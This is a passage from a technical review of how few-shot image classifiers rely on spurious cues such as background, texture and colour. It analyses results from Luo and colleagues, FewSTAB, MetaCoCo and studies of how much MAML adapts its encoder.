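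When tested on original images, models trained on original images did slightly better, except for the prototypical network with five shots, which did half a point better after training on crops. Only the cosine classifier's 1.9-point difference with five shots is clearly larger than the reported uncertainty. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to a change of domain, since a model trained on crops has never seen a small object in a cluttered scene. In their class-by-class comparison, training on crops lowered accuracy most for malamutes (12.0 points), golden retrievers (10.3) and dalmatians (9.7), which fill about half of their photographs. It improved accuracy for trifles and theatre curtains, which fill about 70%.

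Object size cannot be the whole explanation, because the same three dog breeds also lost three to six points on cropped tests, where they fill the frame. Perhaps the surroundings in the training images helped the encoder learn something useful about dogs. The class figures do not average to the overall differences, so they are better for ranking the classes than for estimating the size of the effect.

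Background still mattered with far more training data. After training on the whole base set of miniImageNet, the cosine classifier scored 80.22% on five-shot tests with the original images and 82.86% with cropped images. Luo and colleagues compared it with Exemplar, a contrastive method that trains an encoder to give similar features to two altered views of one image and different features to other images. Exemplar scored lower on the original images, at 78.13%, but reached 85.12% on the crops. Cropping enlarges the objects equally for both models, so size alone does not easily explain why Exemplar gained about seven points and the cosine classifier fewer than three. Exemplar seems to represent objects well but to lose more accuracy when the background is visible. Luo and colleagues therefore used it to locate objects in COSOC, their method for removing background automatically.

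### Why background helps in ordinary classification

Earlier work had found that backgrounds help networks classify images. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish, and edited the images to separate the objects from their surroundings. Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40–50% of the original test photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A network trained on unedited photographs scored 85.95% on unedited test photographs, but only 63.23% with the backgrounds blacked out.

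Part of that loss comes from the editing, since the network was not trained on objects surrounded by black. Xiao and colleagues therefore also pasted each object onto a new background. The same network scored 73.80% when the background came from another image of the same class and 53.58% when it came from a random class. Cutting and pasting affects both figures, so the 20-point difference is a better measure of how much the network relied on background.

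The ordinary network did not have to rely on the background as much as it did. A network trained on objects against black scored 84.20% on test images of the same kind, almost as well as the ordinary network did on unedited photographs. The objects alone therefore contain nearly enough information, but the ordinary network also used the background because it was available and helped. For about 35% of the test images, that network needed the background to get the answer right.

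Luo and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and their own to the change of classes. In ImageNet-9, the training and test images show the same nine classes, so a link between water and fish holds in both sets. In a few-shot test the classes are new, so that link is no more useful than the one between dogs and autumn leaves. The two studies are not exactly comparable, because Xiao and colleagues kept the objects at their original size while Luo and colleagues enlarged them. But the explanation is plausible and does not depend on the exact numbers.

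The small support set gives another reason, which would apply even if the classes stayed the same. Suppose again that 60% of bird photographs and 10% of squirrel photographs contain a branch. An ordinary classifier with plenty of training images can learn that a branch means a bird, which is right for 75% of images if the classes are equally common. A one-shot model has to infer the rule from two photographs:

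- With probability 54%, only the bird has a branch. The model learns the right rule and is correct 75% of the time.
- With probability 4%, only the squirrel has a branch. The model learns the rule backwards and is correct 25% of the time.
- With probability 42%, both photographs have a branch or neither does. The branch is no help, and the model is correct 50% of the time.

The average is 62.5%. The branch still helps, but much less than it helped the ordinary classifier. An encoder trained as an ordinary classifier therefore learns to represent the branch more strongly than a one-shot task justifies. The results of Luo and colleagues show no sign that episodic training corrects this, although it should, because it scores the encoder on one-shot episodes. Cropping the test images helped the prototypical network about as much as the cosine classifier.

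### Simple cues come first

A convolutional network can identify snow, fur or redness from a small patch of an image. It begins by computing features of such patches and usually ends by averaging features over the whole image. There may be hundreds of patches of snow, so the average preserves the information. The outline of a vase exists only in the relation between edges that are far apart, and the network needs several layers to combine them. Colour is the extreme case because a network can recognise a colour category by finding a single pixel of that colour, as *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) points out.

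Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, which is known as *simplicity bias*. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) proves an extreme version of this for linear networks with bias terms. Early in training, these networks learn to give the same output for every input, based only on how common each label is. Later training may not correct an early preference for a simple cue. Once that cue classifies most images correctly, the loss and its gradient are small, so the network gets little further training on cues that take longer to learn.

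Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested which cue a network uses when several work equally well. They added colour to dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes on a black background. In the training images, colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. For example, every image with the first label might show a small red square. The test images broke these combinations, so a network's answer to a small blue ellipse, say, showed which cue it was using.

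Scimeca and colleagues found that a plain feed-forward network, a residual network and a vision transformer all relied on colour far more than on any other cue. Accuracy was near 100% when the researchers scored the predictions by colour. When they scored them by any other cue, the feed-forward network and the transformer got about 33%, which is chance for three labels. The residual network made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The preference for colour hardly changed over ten random starting points. When the researchers left colour out of the set of predictive cues, the networks used scale instead, which suggests that removing colour does not by itself make a network use shape.

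Scimeca and colleagues attribute the networks' order of preference to the length of each cue's shortest description. More settings of a network's parameters produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. Their estimates of each cue's complexity matched the networks' preferences well. However, colour is unusually easy to learn in the dSprites dataset, because each object is a single flat colour on black. On photographs of faces, no cue dominated in the same way. The networks preferred ethnicity to gender and age, which Scimeca and colleagues link to skin colour. They trained the networks with ordinary supervised learning, not few-shot episodes.

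### Texture

The best-known evidence that networks prefer local cues in natural images comes from *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that people classified these images almost exclusively by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet showed a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on the architecture.

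The size of this texture bias depends on how a network is trained and tested. According to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), random cropping during training increases it, while colour distortion, noise and blur reduce it substantially. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, adapted the cue-conflict images to a procedure closer to the one psychologists use with children, who learn to extend a new word to objects of the same shape. Under those conditions, a wide range of pretrained networks preferred shape. Extending a new word from one object to others resembles a one-shot task, so ImageNet classification figures may overstate the texture bias of few-shot models.

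Ringer, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Texture Bias Of CNNs Limits Few-Shot Classification Performance*, studied few-shot models directly. They made ten altered copies of each miniImageNet training image, using a technique called style transfer to replace its texture with that of another picture. At full strength the small images became unrecognisable even to people, so they used a weaker setting. They then trained prototypical networks on different mixtures and tested them on ordinary images of novel classes. The 5-way 5-shot accuracies were:

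- 76.8% after training on ordinary images
- 72.9% after training on altered images only
- 78.8% after training on a mixture

One version also averaged over altered copies of the support and query images at test time. Its accuracy peaked at 80.4% when about 30% of the training data had altered textures, and fell when the share was higher.

Ringer and colleagues contrast this two-point gain with ordinary classification, where earlier researchers found that a similar mixture slightly reduced accuracy. Texture, like background, may therefore be more useful when the classes stay the same than when they change. The gain is only indirect evidence for this, because the altered copies also give the network more varied training data, and style transfer changes colours as well as textures. Accuracy also fell when too many images were altered, which shows that texture is still useful for novel classes.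 Ringer and colleagues did not train MAML on the altered images.

Texture may also limit few-shot models that outline objects instead of naming them. *On the Texture Bias for Few-Shot CNN Segmentation* (Azad, Fayjie and colleagues, 2020) presents a network for this task with filters that weaken fine local detail in its features.

In Luo and colleagues' tests on cropped images, Exemplar's advantage over the cosine classifier was largest for electric guitars (17 points) and vases (11 points), whose shapes vary little between examples. It did worse on ferrets and golden retrievers, whose outlines change with the viewpoint. Luo and colleagues conjecture that contrastive training favours shape.

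### Colour in few-shot models

The most direct few-shot evidence on colour comes from Padmanabhan, Gowda and colleagues, in *LSFSL*, who gave each class in miniImageNet its own tint. Their baseline uses plain pretraining, then fits a logistic regression to the features of the support images. They applied the tints to different parts of the data and measured 5-way accuracy, in per cent:

| Images with a tint for each class | 1-shot | 5-shot |
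|---|---|---|
| None | 62.02 | 79.64 |
| Query images | 59.05 | 74.87 |
| Support images | 55.50 | 68.78 |
| Base-class images | 46.70 | 66.02 |
| Base-class and query images | 40.18 | 50.47 |
| Base-class and support images | 31.34 | 37.50 |

With five shots, tinting only the support images lowered accuracy by 11 points, and tinting only the base-class images lowered it by 14. Tinting both lowered it by 42, far more than the two losses added together. This fits the shape and colour example. The tinted base classes train the encoder to represent tint strongly, and the tinted support images lead the head to use it, so the model fails on queries without a tint.

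The five-shot accuracy of prototypical networks fell from 76.50% to 28.67% when the queries were tinted and the support images were not. The baseline lost only five points when its queries alone were tinted. Either prototypical networks are far more sensitive to tint, or the base-class images in their test were tinted too.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also trained the baseline alongside a second network that received only the edges in each image, and encouraged the two to agree. This raised five-shot accuracy from 68.78% to 79.24% when only the support images had tints, and from 37.50% to 44.99% in the hardest condition. Information about shape therefore reduced the reliance on tint, but most of the loss in accuracy remained when the base classes were tinted.

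This evidence is thinner than the evidence on background. Luo and colleagues worked with the natural surroundings of real objects, whereas a tint over the whole image is an artificial cue that few photograph collections would contain. None of the tint conditions colours the support and query images the same way, so the results do not show how much accuracy differs between matched and mismatched episodes. Scimeca and colleagues found a preference for colour, but they used artificial shapes and ordinary training. None of these experiments changes the natural colour of an object, such as a red car or a yellow bird, within a few-shot episode, and none tests MAML.

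Other researchers think few-shot models should use colour more. In *Color as the Impetus* (2025), Qi, Liu and Qiu argue that people learn new categories quickly partly because they perceive colour so well. Their ColorSense model splits each image into one lightness channel and two colour channels, extracts features from each separately, and exchanges information between the channels over several rounds. It reached 99.95% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, compared with 96.2% for the best earlier system they list. Their *MetaLab* (2025) uses separate branches for lightness and colour, and scored 98.33% on the same benchmark with 15 query images per class.

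It is not clear that colour is responsible for these very high accuracies. When Qi and colleagues replaced ColorSense's colour space with ordinary red, green and blue channels, or with any of three other colour spaces, its accuracy on miniImageNet stayed between 99.93% and 99.98%. Both models take their final prediction from the lightness branch, and *MetaLab* notes that lightness features generally separate the classes better than colour features. Unlike prototypical networks, both models also compare the query images with one another. On one benchmark of plant and animal species, MetaLab's accuracy rose from 61% to 99% when the rounds of exchange increased from 8 to 15, with the colour space unchanged. Testing the same models on greyscale images would measure colour's contribution much better, but none of the reported comparisons removes colour.

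The general argument for using colour is still sound, because whether colour is a spurious cue depends on the classes. Plumage colour helps to define many bird species, so a model that ignored it would lose useful information. An airliner's colours, however, usually indicate the airline rather than the aircraft type. ColorSense scored 99.97% on a benchmark of bird species and 99.99% on one of aircraft types. If its accuracy came mainly from colour, one might expect a higher score on birds, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference.

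A cue can be worth using even if it is not part of the definition. In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) compare such a cue to the prevalence of a disease, which helps a doctor interpret an ambiguous test result. On coloured digits and chest X-rays, they estimated how the cue and label were related in the new setting and adjusted the model's predictions to match. Where that relation was strong in either direction, the adjusted models did better than models trained to ignore the cue. The method needs training data with labels for the cue and a sample of unlabelled images from the new setting. A few-shot model usually has neither, and a support set with one or five images per class gives only a rough estimate of how reliable colour will be.

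## Image benchmarks that measure reliance on spurious cues

Cropping or tinting a photograph removes or adds a cue, but it also changes other things, such as the size of the object. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the photographs unedited and controlling which ones go into the support and query sets. FewSTAB does this with existing datasets, using captions to find suitable images. MetaCoCo is a new collection in which every image has a label for its context as well as its class.

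### How FewSTAB builds an episode

Zheng and colleagues designed FewSTAB so that a model that learns a spurious cue from an episode's support images, for example of vases and bowls, will misclassify the query images.

1. A captioning model lists the attributes of every test image. A photograph of a green vase on a wooden table yields "green", "wooden" and "table".
2. A program draws the classes at random and gives each one its own spurious cue, here blue for vases and green for bowls.
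3. It fills the support set with images that have their own class's cue and no other class's. The support vases are blue and the support bowls are green.
4. For the query set, it looks for images that lack their own class's cue and have another class's. Green vases and blue bowls qualify.
5. From these candidates, it keeps the images with the fewest other common attributes.

The last step uses a score. For each attribute *a* that is not one of the chosen cues, let p_a be the share of a class's candidates that have it. The score of an image *x* is the sum over its own attributes:

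$$s(x) = \sum_{a \in x} p_a$$

If 40% of the candidate vases stand on a table and 10% hold flowers, an image with both scores 0.5 (0.4 + 0.1) and an image with neither scores 0. The program selects the images with the lowest scores. Otherwise, a model could ignore the colour and still classify a green vase correctly by using a different shortcut, such as a table that also appears under the blue vases.

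When a class has too few suitable images, the program accepts queries that merely lack their own class's cue. If there are still too few, it starts again with a new episode.

### Worst-class accuracy

FewSTAB scores a model by its *worst-class accuracy*. Let M_c(t) be the share of class *c*'s query images that the model labels correctly in episode *t*. Over T episodes,

$$\text{worst-class accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{c}\, M_c(t)$$

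If a model's accuracies on the five classes in an episode are 90%, 80%, 80%, 70% and 30%, its ordinary accuracy is 70% and its worst-class accuracy is 30%. Worst-class accuracy gives some protection against captioning errors. In one episode that Zheng and colleagues show, the cue for eggnog is a cup, but some of the eggnog queries contain cups that the captioning model missed. A model that relies on cups does well on eggnog, but this doesn't affect its worst-class accuracy if it does worse on another class.

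The measure also has a lower chance level than average accuracy. In a 5-way episode with 15 query images per class, a model that guesses independently on each image has an expected accuracy of 20%, but accuracy on its worst class averages about 9%.

Zheng and colleagues trained ten methods with the same encoder, the 12-layer residual network ResNet-12, and tested each on 3,000 episodes. The table gives worst-class accuracy in per cent on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet for seven of the methods. LEO resembles MAML but adapts a compressed code and generates the weights from it. Baseline++ is Chen and colleagues' version of fine-tuning, which compares directions in feature space, and RFS fits a logistic regression to the features of a pretrained encoder. In the middle column, the support images are random but FewSTAB selects the queries.

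| Method | Random episodes | Random support, selected queries | Biased episodes | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL | 25.37 | 19.69 | 14.83 | 10.54 |
| BOIL | 15.21 | 13.88 | 13.09 | 2.12 |
| LEO | 41.33 | 34.33 | 26.31 | 15.02 |
| R2D2 | 50.84 | 44.01 | 35.37 | 15.47 |
| Prototypical network | 51.95 | 43.37 | 32.07 | 19.88 |
| Baseline++ | 44.94 | 37.70 | 29.52 | 15.42 |
| RFS | 55.66 | 48.17 | 36.85 | 18.81 |
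| Average of all ten | 43.87 | 37.20 | 28.83 | 15.05 |

Every method does worse on the biased episodes than on random ones. In a random episode, a cue may hold for some query images and fail for others, so this drop probably understates the accuracy gap between matched episodes, where the cue always holds, and mismatched episodes, where it always fails.

### How much of the drop comes from the cue

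Zheng and colleagues measured what each part of the query selection contributes on five-shot miniImageNet. Selecting queries that lacked their own class's cue lowered worst-class accuracy by 5.13 points on average. Also requiring the queries to have another class's cue increased the drop to 13.30 points, and choosing the candidates with the fewest other common attributes increased it to 15.05.

The large increase from 5.13 to 13.30 is what one would expect from a shortcut. If a model has learned that vases are blue and bowls are green, a white vase removes a helpful cue, while a green vase also pushes the model towards "bowl". In the shape and colour example, a neutral colour removes the a_c² term from the margin, and a misleading colour subtracts a_c² instead.

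However, a photograph with another class's cue may be harder to classify even if the model doesn't rely on that cue. In an episode from tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark drawn from ImageNet, the support image of a malamute has a rocky background, and most of the malamute queries include a bike, which is the cue for the class "valley". A dog next to a bike is likely to be smaller or partly hidden, so even a model that had learned nothing about bikes might do worse on these queries.

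The middle column of the table helps separate these explanations. Zheng and colleagues found that the selected queries lowered worst-class accuracy by 6.67 points even when the support images were random. Giving the support images their cues lowered it by a further 8.4 points. This second drop is much better evidence of a shortcut, because the queries were chosen the same way in both conditions. On tieredImageNet, 15.75 points of the 26.12-point drop occurred even with random support images, as did 7.94 of 14.72 points on CUB-200, a collection of bird species.

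Harder images may not account for all of the 6.67 points, because random support images also contain spurious cues at their natural rate. If many lions in the collection stand in grass, a random support set will often contain grass, and a model that relies on grass will do worse on queries without it. Shortcuts therefore probably account for between 8 and 15 points of the average drop on miniImageNet.

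Captioning errors could also make the queries harder. If the captioning model misses the lion in a single photograph, "lion" passes as a spurious cue for lions, and an episode that uses this cue will have queries whose captions don't mention a lion. Zheng and colleagues argue that words for the class itself cannot become cues, because they apply to every image of the class and so fail the second condition of the definition, but this assumes a perfect captioning model. With about 190 attributes per class, the program will rarely draw the class name, though it may draw parts of the object more often. Zheng and colleagues noticed this problem in CUB-200, where a second captioning model, BLIP, added 11 attributes that concern birds in general, such as "beak" and "wing". They think this made the episodes easier, because a classifier can legitimately use such features. It could equally make them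 harder, since a query whose caption lacks "beak" may show a bird whose head is out of view.

### BOIL, the rankings and MAML

BOIL loses only 2.12 points, but this does not show that it resists spurious cues. It scores just 15.21% on random episodes, about six points above guessing, so a 15-point loss would have taken it almost to zero.

BOIL's worst-class accuracy is low even though its ordinary accuracy on five-shot miniImageNet is 72.80%, close to the 74.46% of prototypical networks. For its worst class to average 15%, the other four must average about 87%, so BOIL seems to neglect one class almost completely in a typical episode. More examples don't help much, since its worst-class accuracy on random one-shot episodes is 14.93%. Whatever the cause, BOIL's worst-class accuracy is so low without a planted cue that it can barely show the effect of adding one.

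ANIL's score drops by 10.54 points, the second-smallest drop, but this is 42% of its score on random episodes, the largest proportional drop of any method. The robustness ranking therefore depends heavily on whether the drop is measured in points or as a proportion.

Zheng and colleagues argue that FewSTAB shows a new pattern of robustness among the methods. They compared the methods' rankings on random and biased episodes using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.96 on miniImageNet, 0.96 on tieredImageNet and 1.00 on CUB-200 with one shot, and 0.95, 0.90 and 0.94 with five shots. They emphasise that the five-shot values are lower, but all six are very high for a test meant to measure something new.

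On five-shot miniImageNet, the bottom five methods rank in the same order on random and biased episodes. RFS and two attention-based methods, CAN and RENet, take the top three places in both rankings, and on biased episodes they are within 0.7 points of each other, about the size of the uncertainty. The one clear change is that R2D2 is 1.1 points behind prototypical networks on random episodes but 3.3 points ahead on biased ones, so it seems to depend less on the planted cues.

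Zheng and colleagues also plot ordinary accuracy against worst-class accuracy on biased episodes, and the rankings of the methods differ more in this comparison. BOIL, for instance, beats LEO and Baseline++ on ordinary accuracy but is far behind both on worst-class accuracy in biased episodes. The comparison changes both the episodes and the measure, and for BOIL the change of measure accounts for nearly all of the difference.

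The high rank correlations also weaken an argument for the captioning models. When Zheng and colleagues replaced their main captioning model, ViT-GPT2, with BLIP, the ranking of the methods hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 to 1.00, even though the two models' attribute lists differed considerably. On miniImageNet, ViT-GPT2 found only 34% of the attributes that BLIP listed, and BLIP found 31% of those that ViT-GPT2 listed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that detection accuracy has little effect on the comparison of methods. But random episodes, which use no captions, give nearly the same ranking, so agreement between the two versions is weak evidence that either has identified the right cues. It is more reassuring that both versions produce a large drop.

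MAML appears only in a separate test of a causal adjustment, not among the ten methods. Its worst-class accuracy on biased miniImageNet episodes in that test was 13.29% with one shot and 28.70% with five. These figures do not show how much MAML relies on the cues, because there is no score for random episodes to subtract them from. They also come from a different training set-up, so comparing them with ANIL's 14.83% is risky.

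More recent methods have much the same problem as the ten in the main comparison. Zheng and colleagues tested three of them on five-shot miniImageNet. Worst-class accuracy was 32% to 39% lower than on random episodes, falling from 45.60% to 27.76% for UniSiam, from 42.15% to 25.54% for PsCo and from 55.20% to 37.32% for BECLR.

### Why the drop grows with more shots

The drop on biased episodes is larger with five shots than with one, even though more support images should make it easier to learn what a vase is. The averages below combine the scores that Zheng and colleagues report for each of the ten methods.

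| Test images | Shots | Random episodes (%) | Biased episodes (%) | Drop (points) | Drop as a share of the random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1 | 22.3 | 15.1 | 7.2 | 32% |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 43.9 | 28.8 | 15.0 | 34% |
| tieredImageNet | 1 | 27.9 | 15.6 | 12.3 | 44% |
| tieredImageNet | 5 | 52.0 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 50% |
| CUB-200 | 1 | 35.7 | 26.5 | 9.3 | 26% |
| CUB-200 | 5 | 58.9 | 44.1 | 14.7 | 25% |

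Zheng and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the strength of the planted correlation. A single blue vase may also be tall, made of glass and next to a window, and nothing in the support set shows that blue is the important property. Five blue vases differ in most of these ways but are all blue. As in the earlier calculation with a fence, extra images weaken accidental cues but not a planted one, so adding images raises the score more in random episodes than in biased ones.

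This also means that both kinds of episode in the one-shot comparison are misleading. A random support image already has a background and colours that many queries do not share, so planting a cue does less additional harm.

The other explanation is that the one-shot scores are too low to fall far. On miniImageNet, the average score in random one-shot episodes is 22.3%, against about 9% for guessing, so a 15-point drop would take the methods below chance. As a share of the score in random episodes, the drop hardly changes between one shot and five on miniImageNet or CUB-200, and it rises only moderately on tieredImageNet. If we first subtract the 9% for guessing, the share lost on miniImageNet falls from about 53% with one shot to 43% with five. That adjustment is debatable, because a cue that points to the wrong class can push accuracy below chance.

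RFS and Baseline++ allow the cleanest comparison between one-shot and five-shot results because they use the same pretrained encoder for both tests. The eight other methods train on one-shot episodes for the one-shot test and on five-shot episodes for the five-shot test, so their encoders differ. On miniImageNet, RFS drops by 9.1 points with one shot and 18.8 with five, while Baseline++ drops by 7.9 and 15.4. Each of these four drops is 34% of the corresponding random score.

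The doubled drop therefore does not establish that reliance on the cue doubled. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the scores alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes. Zheng and colleagues report the test with random support images and selected queries only for five shots. Repeating it at one shot would show how much of the one-shot drop depends on planting the cue.

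Adding support images helps even when they all share a spurious cue. Average worst-class accuracy on the biased miniImageNet episodes nearly doubles from one shot to five, presumably because the extra images also show more of the object. Using more shots in meta-training helps less consistently. Zheng and colleagues trained the eight episodic methods on one-shot and on five-shot episodes, then tested both versions on biased episodes with one, five and ten shots. Which version did better, and by how much, varied with the method and the number of test shots.

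### MetaCoCo: photographs with labelled contexts

Zhang and colleagues built MetaCoCo by searching the web for combinations of a class and a context, such as "dog on grass". It has 100 classes of common objects and 155 contexts. They started from about a million images, spent some 2,500 hours removing unsuitable ones, and kept an image only if two annotators agreed on it. They report 175,637 final images in the introduction but 17.6k in the description of the data. The second figure is probably a slip for 176k, since the class counts add up to about 175,400.

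An episode counts as mismatched here if the query images have different contexts from the support images, such as dogs in snow instead of on grass. Zhang and colleagues tested eight methods on matched and mismatched episodes, including ANIL, R2D2, prototypical networks and plain fine-tuning, with one and five shots. The methods did better when the contexts matched.

This comparison isolates the effect of context far better than a single accuracy score, because the classes and the trained model stay the same. However, Zhang and colleagues present it only as a bar chart without exact figures, and MAML is not one of the eight methods. The test is also milder than FewSTAB's, because the new context in a mismatched episode does not have to belong to another class in that episode. If the queries show dogs in snow and no support image contains snow, the model loses a helpful cue but is not steered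 towards a particular wrong answer. In Ye and colleagues' terms, this is diversity shift rather than correlation shift.

Many of the contexts in MetaCoCo are colours, sizes, materials or poses rather than backgrounds. Colour is especially common in the test classes. For T-shirts, sweaters, couches, keyboards and curtains, every context is a colour or shade. There are 186 white T-shirts and 80 blue ones, and 215 black keyboards and 197 white ones. An episode with white T-shirts in the support set and blue ones in the query set changes the natural colour of the object, which the experiments with tinted images did not do. MetaCoCo could therefore provide direct evidence on whether few-shot models rely on colour if researchers reported the accuracy gap separately for colours and backgrounds.

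### Low accuracy on MetaCoCo is weak evidence

The main results on MetaCoCo do not separate matched from mismatched episodes. The next table gives percentage accuracy on 5-way episodes for models with a ResNet-12 encoder. The miniImageNet figures come from Zheng and colleagues.

| Method | MetaCoCo, 1-shot | MetaCoCo, 5-shot | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 45.01 | 54.21 | – | – |
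| ANIL | 36.58 | 50.54 | 51.75 | 67.68 |
| BOIL | 44.09 | 55.61 | 58.43 | 72.80 |
| R2D2 | 45.25 | 60.14 | 59.30 | 74.36 |
| Prototypical network | 42.69 | 59.50 | 57.60 | 74.46 |
| Baseline++ | 46.95 | 58.50 | 56.48 | 71.14 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.78 | 60.78 | – | – |

MAML trails plain fine-tuning by less than two points with one shot and by more than six with five. With five shots, the methods tested on both datasets score 12 to 18 points lower on MetaCoCo than on miniImageNet. Zhang and colleagues take this lower accuracy as evidence that existing methods cannot cope with spurious correlations, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

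The meta-training and test classes contain different kinds of objects. Zhang and colleagues put the 64 classes with the most images into meta-training, and these include many animals and vehicles. The 20 test classes are mostly clothes, furniture and other household objects, such as ties, sinks and picture frames. An encoder that has learned to tell wolves from foxes may simply be less useful for telling coats from sweaters.

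Another reason for doubt is that many of the contexts barely predict the class in the training data. Water is the context for 15% of the dog photographs, 13% of the cats, 14% of the birds and 14% of the bears. It therefore hardly helps to tell these animals apart, and meta-training on them does little to reward using water as a cue. Some contexts are more informative. Wood, for instance, is the context for over a third of the tables and none of these animals. But across the whole dataset, class and context are less strongly linked than its purpose might suggest. A strong link can still arise in a small support set, by chance or by design, so the matched and mismatched episodes are much more informative than the main results.

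Zhang and colleagues' second measure of how strongly MetaCoCo involves spurious correlations uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to compare each image with its class name. The average similarity was 0.142 on MetaCoCo and 0.211 on miniImageNet, and they attribute the lower value to contexts that weaken the link between image and label. Other datasets in their comparison also have low values, such as 0.164 for Stanford Cars and 0.173 for the satellite images of EuroSAT, so a low similarity may mean only that CLIP does not closely associate the class name with that kind of picture.

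Some of the low scores seem more likely to come from a failure in training than from an effect of context. Versa, another meta-learning method, scored exactly 10.00%, the chance level, on 10-way one-shot episodes with all three encoders that Zhang and colleagues tried. Its score did not vary between episodes, which suggests that the model gave the same answer to every query. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that contexts have more effect when a task is harder.

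The gain from additional support images is also evidence against a strong effect of context in the main results. Prototypical networks gain 16.8 points from one shot to five on MetaCoCo and 16.9 on miniImageNet, and R2D2 gains about 15 on both. If all five support images usually shared a misleading context, the gain on MetaCoCo would probably be smaller. An ordinary episode probably draws its five dog images from several contexts, which makes it easier for the model to identify what the dogs have in common.

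### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later research has extended these benchmarks and added new ones, but not all of them test the same thing. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes animal classes from MetaCoCo, leaves out two at a time, and tests whether a model can recognise that an image belongs to none of the remaining classes, although it shares a context with them. This is a related weakness, but the task is to reject unknown classes rather than learn new ones from a few examples.

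*Enhancing Environmental Robustness in Few-shot Learning via Conditional Representation Learning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RD-FSL, a benchmark of more than 400,000 images in six datasets. At least three people judged whether each image was easy enough to be a support image or difficult enough to be a query. The difficult images show objects that are camouflaged, incomplete, blurred or very small (less than about 1% of the picture). The camouflaged images are the most relevant to spurious cues, because the object and its background have a similar colour and texture. However, about three-quarters of the benchmark's images are ancient Chinese inscriptions, where the background matters much less than in photographs of animals.

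RD-FSL does not reverse a pairing of class and cue, so a low score on it is not evidence of a shortcut. Guo and colleagues found that existing methods did much worse on its difficult queries than on simpler ones. The choice of query images can therefore lower accuracy substantially without any planted cue, which is a good reason to prefer FewSTAB's comparison between random and planted support images to its total drop in accuracy.

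Familiar backgrounds in the standard benchmarks may also affect the results. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) notes that the classes of miniImageNet overlap considerably in shape, texture, predominant colour and background. An encoder trained on the base classes has therefore already seen many of the backgrounds of the novel classes. This may help it on random episodes, but it also enables it to represent the planted cues well. FewSTAB's drop on miniImageNet might be different for a model that had not seen the test backgrounds in training.

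Another way to measure reliance on a cue is to remove it from the model's description of the class. In *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) did this with models that match images to text and adapt to a task from a few labelled images. Some adaptation methods add a list of visual attributes to each class name. For a mountain bike, a language model's list included wheels and a handle, but also trees and a road. Tian and colleagues deleted the background attributes from such lists by hand for four datasets. These made up less than 7% of all the attributes.

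Average accuracy on new classes rose from 65.30% to 67.66% for the CPL method and from 66.07% to 67.69% for ArGue. On the classes used for adaptation, it rose by less than half a percentage point. The larger gain on new classes fits the view that the background attributes were shortcuts, because a link between bikes and trees does no harm as long as the classes stay the same. The gains are much smaller than FewSTAB's drops, but the two are not comparable, because deleting "trees" from the text does not stop the model from using the trees in the images, and the test images were not chosen to mislead it.

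## Whether adapting the features or using a larger encoder reduces the reliance

MAML's inner loop updates both the encoder and the head, while ANIL and prototypical networks keep the encoder fixed during an episode. If MAML's encoder hardly changes, it will still encode any background or colour cue it learned in meta-training, and MAML should rely on that cue about as much as ANIL does. If the encoder does change, the inner loop could weaken or strengthen the cue.

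The support set alone gives no reason to expect that adapting the encoder will weaken its reliance on the background. When every bird in the support set is on a branch, representing the branch more strongly lowers the support loss, just as representing the beak more strongly does. In the shape and colour example, adapting the encoder enlarged both features by the same factor. The outer loop could in principle find a starting point from which the inner steps shrink background features, but this would lower the query loss only if the queries in meta-training break the pairing between class and background.

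### How much MAML changes its encoder

Raghu and colleagues trained MAML on miniImageNet with an encoder of four convolutional layers, then froze layers during adaptation at test time. Freezing all four lowered accuracy only from 63.1% to 61.0% with five shots and from 46.9% to 46.3% with one. They also scored the similarity of each layer's output before and after adaptation on a scale from 0 to 1. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5.

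ANIL's encoder, which does not adapt during meta-training either, was about as similar to a MAML encoder (0.50) as two MAML encoders from different random starts were to each other (0.51). This suggests that the two methods store much the same cues. However, Raghu and colleagues did not test spurious cues, and a two-point effect of freezing is not negligible when the accuracy gaps in question are only about five points.

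Later work showed that the inner loop can change the features instead of reusing them. Oh and colleagues removed the head and assigned each query to the class with the most similar average features. With five shots, MAML's encoder scored 64.6% before the inner loop and 64.5% after it, while BOIL's rose from 32.0% to 64.6%. Nearly all of BOIL's change was in the last convolutional layer. The earlier layers still detect colours, lines and simple shapes, so BOIL mainly changes how the last layer uses colour.

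BOIL also did better on unfamiliar kinds of image. When trained on birds and tested on cars, it scored 47.3% with five shots, compared with 43.1% for ANIL and 41.2% for MAML. However, this test changes the domain without specifically breaking the link between class and background or colour, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suited BOIL best.

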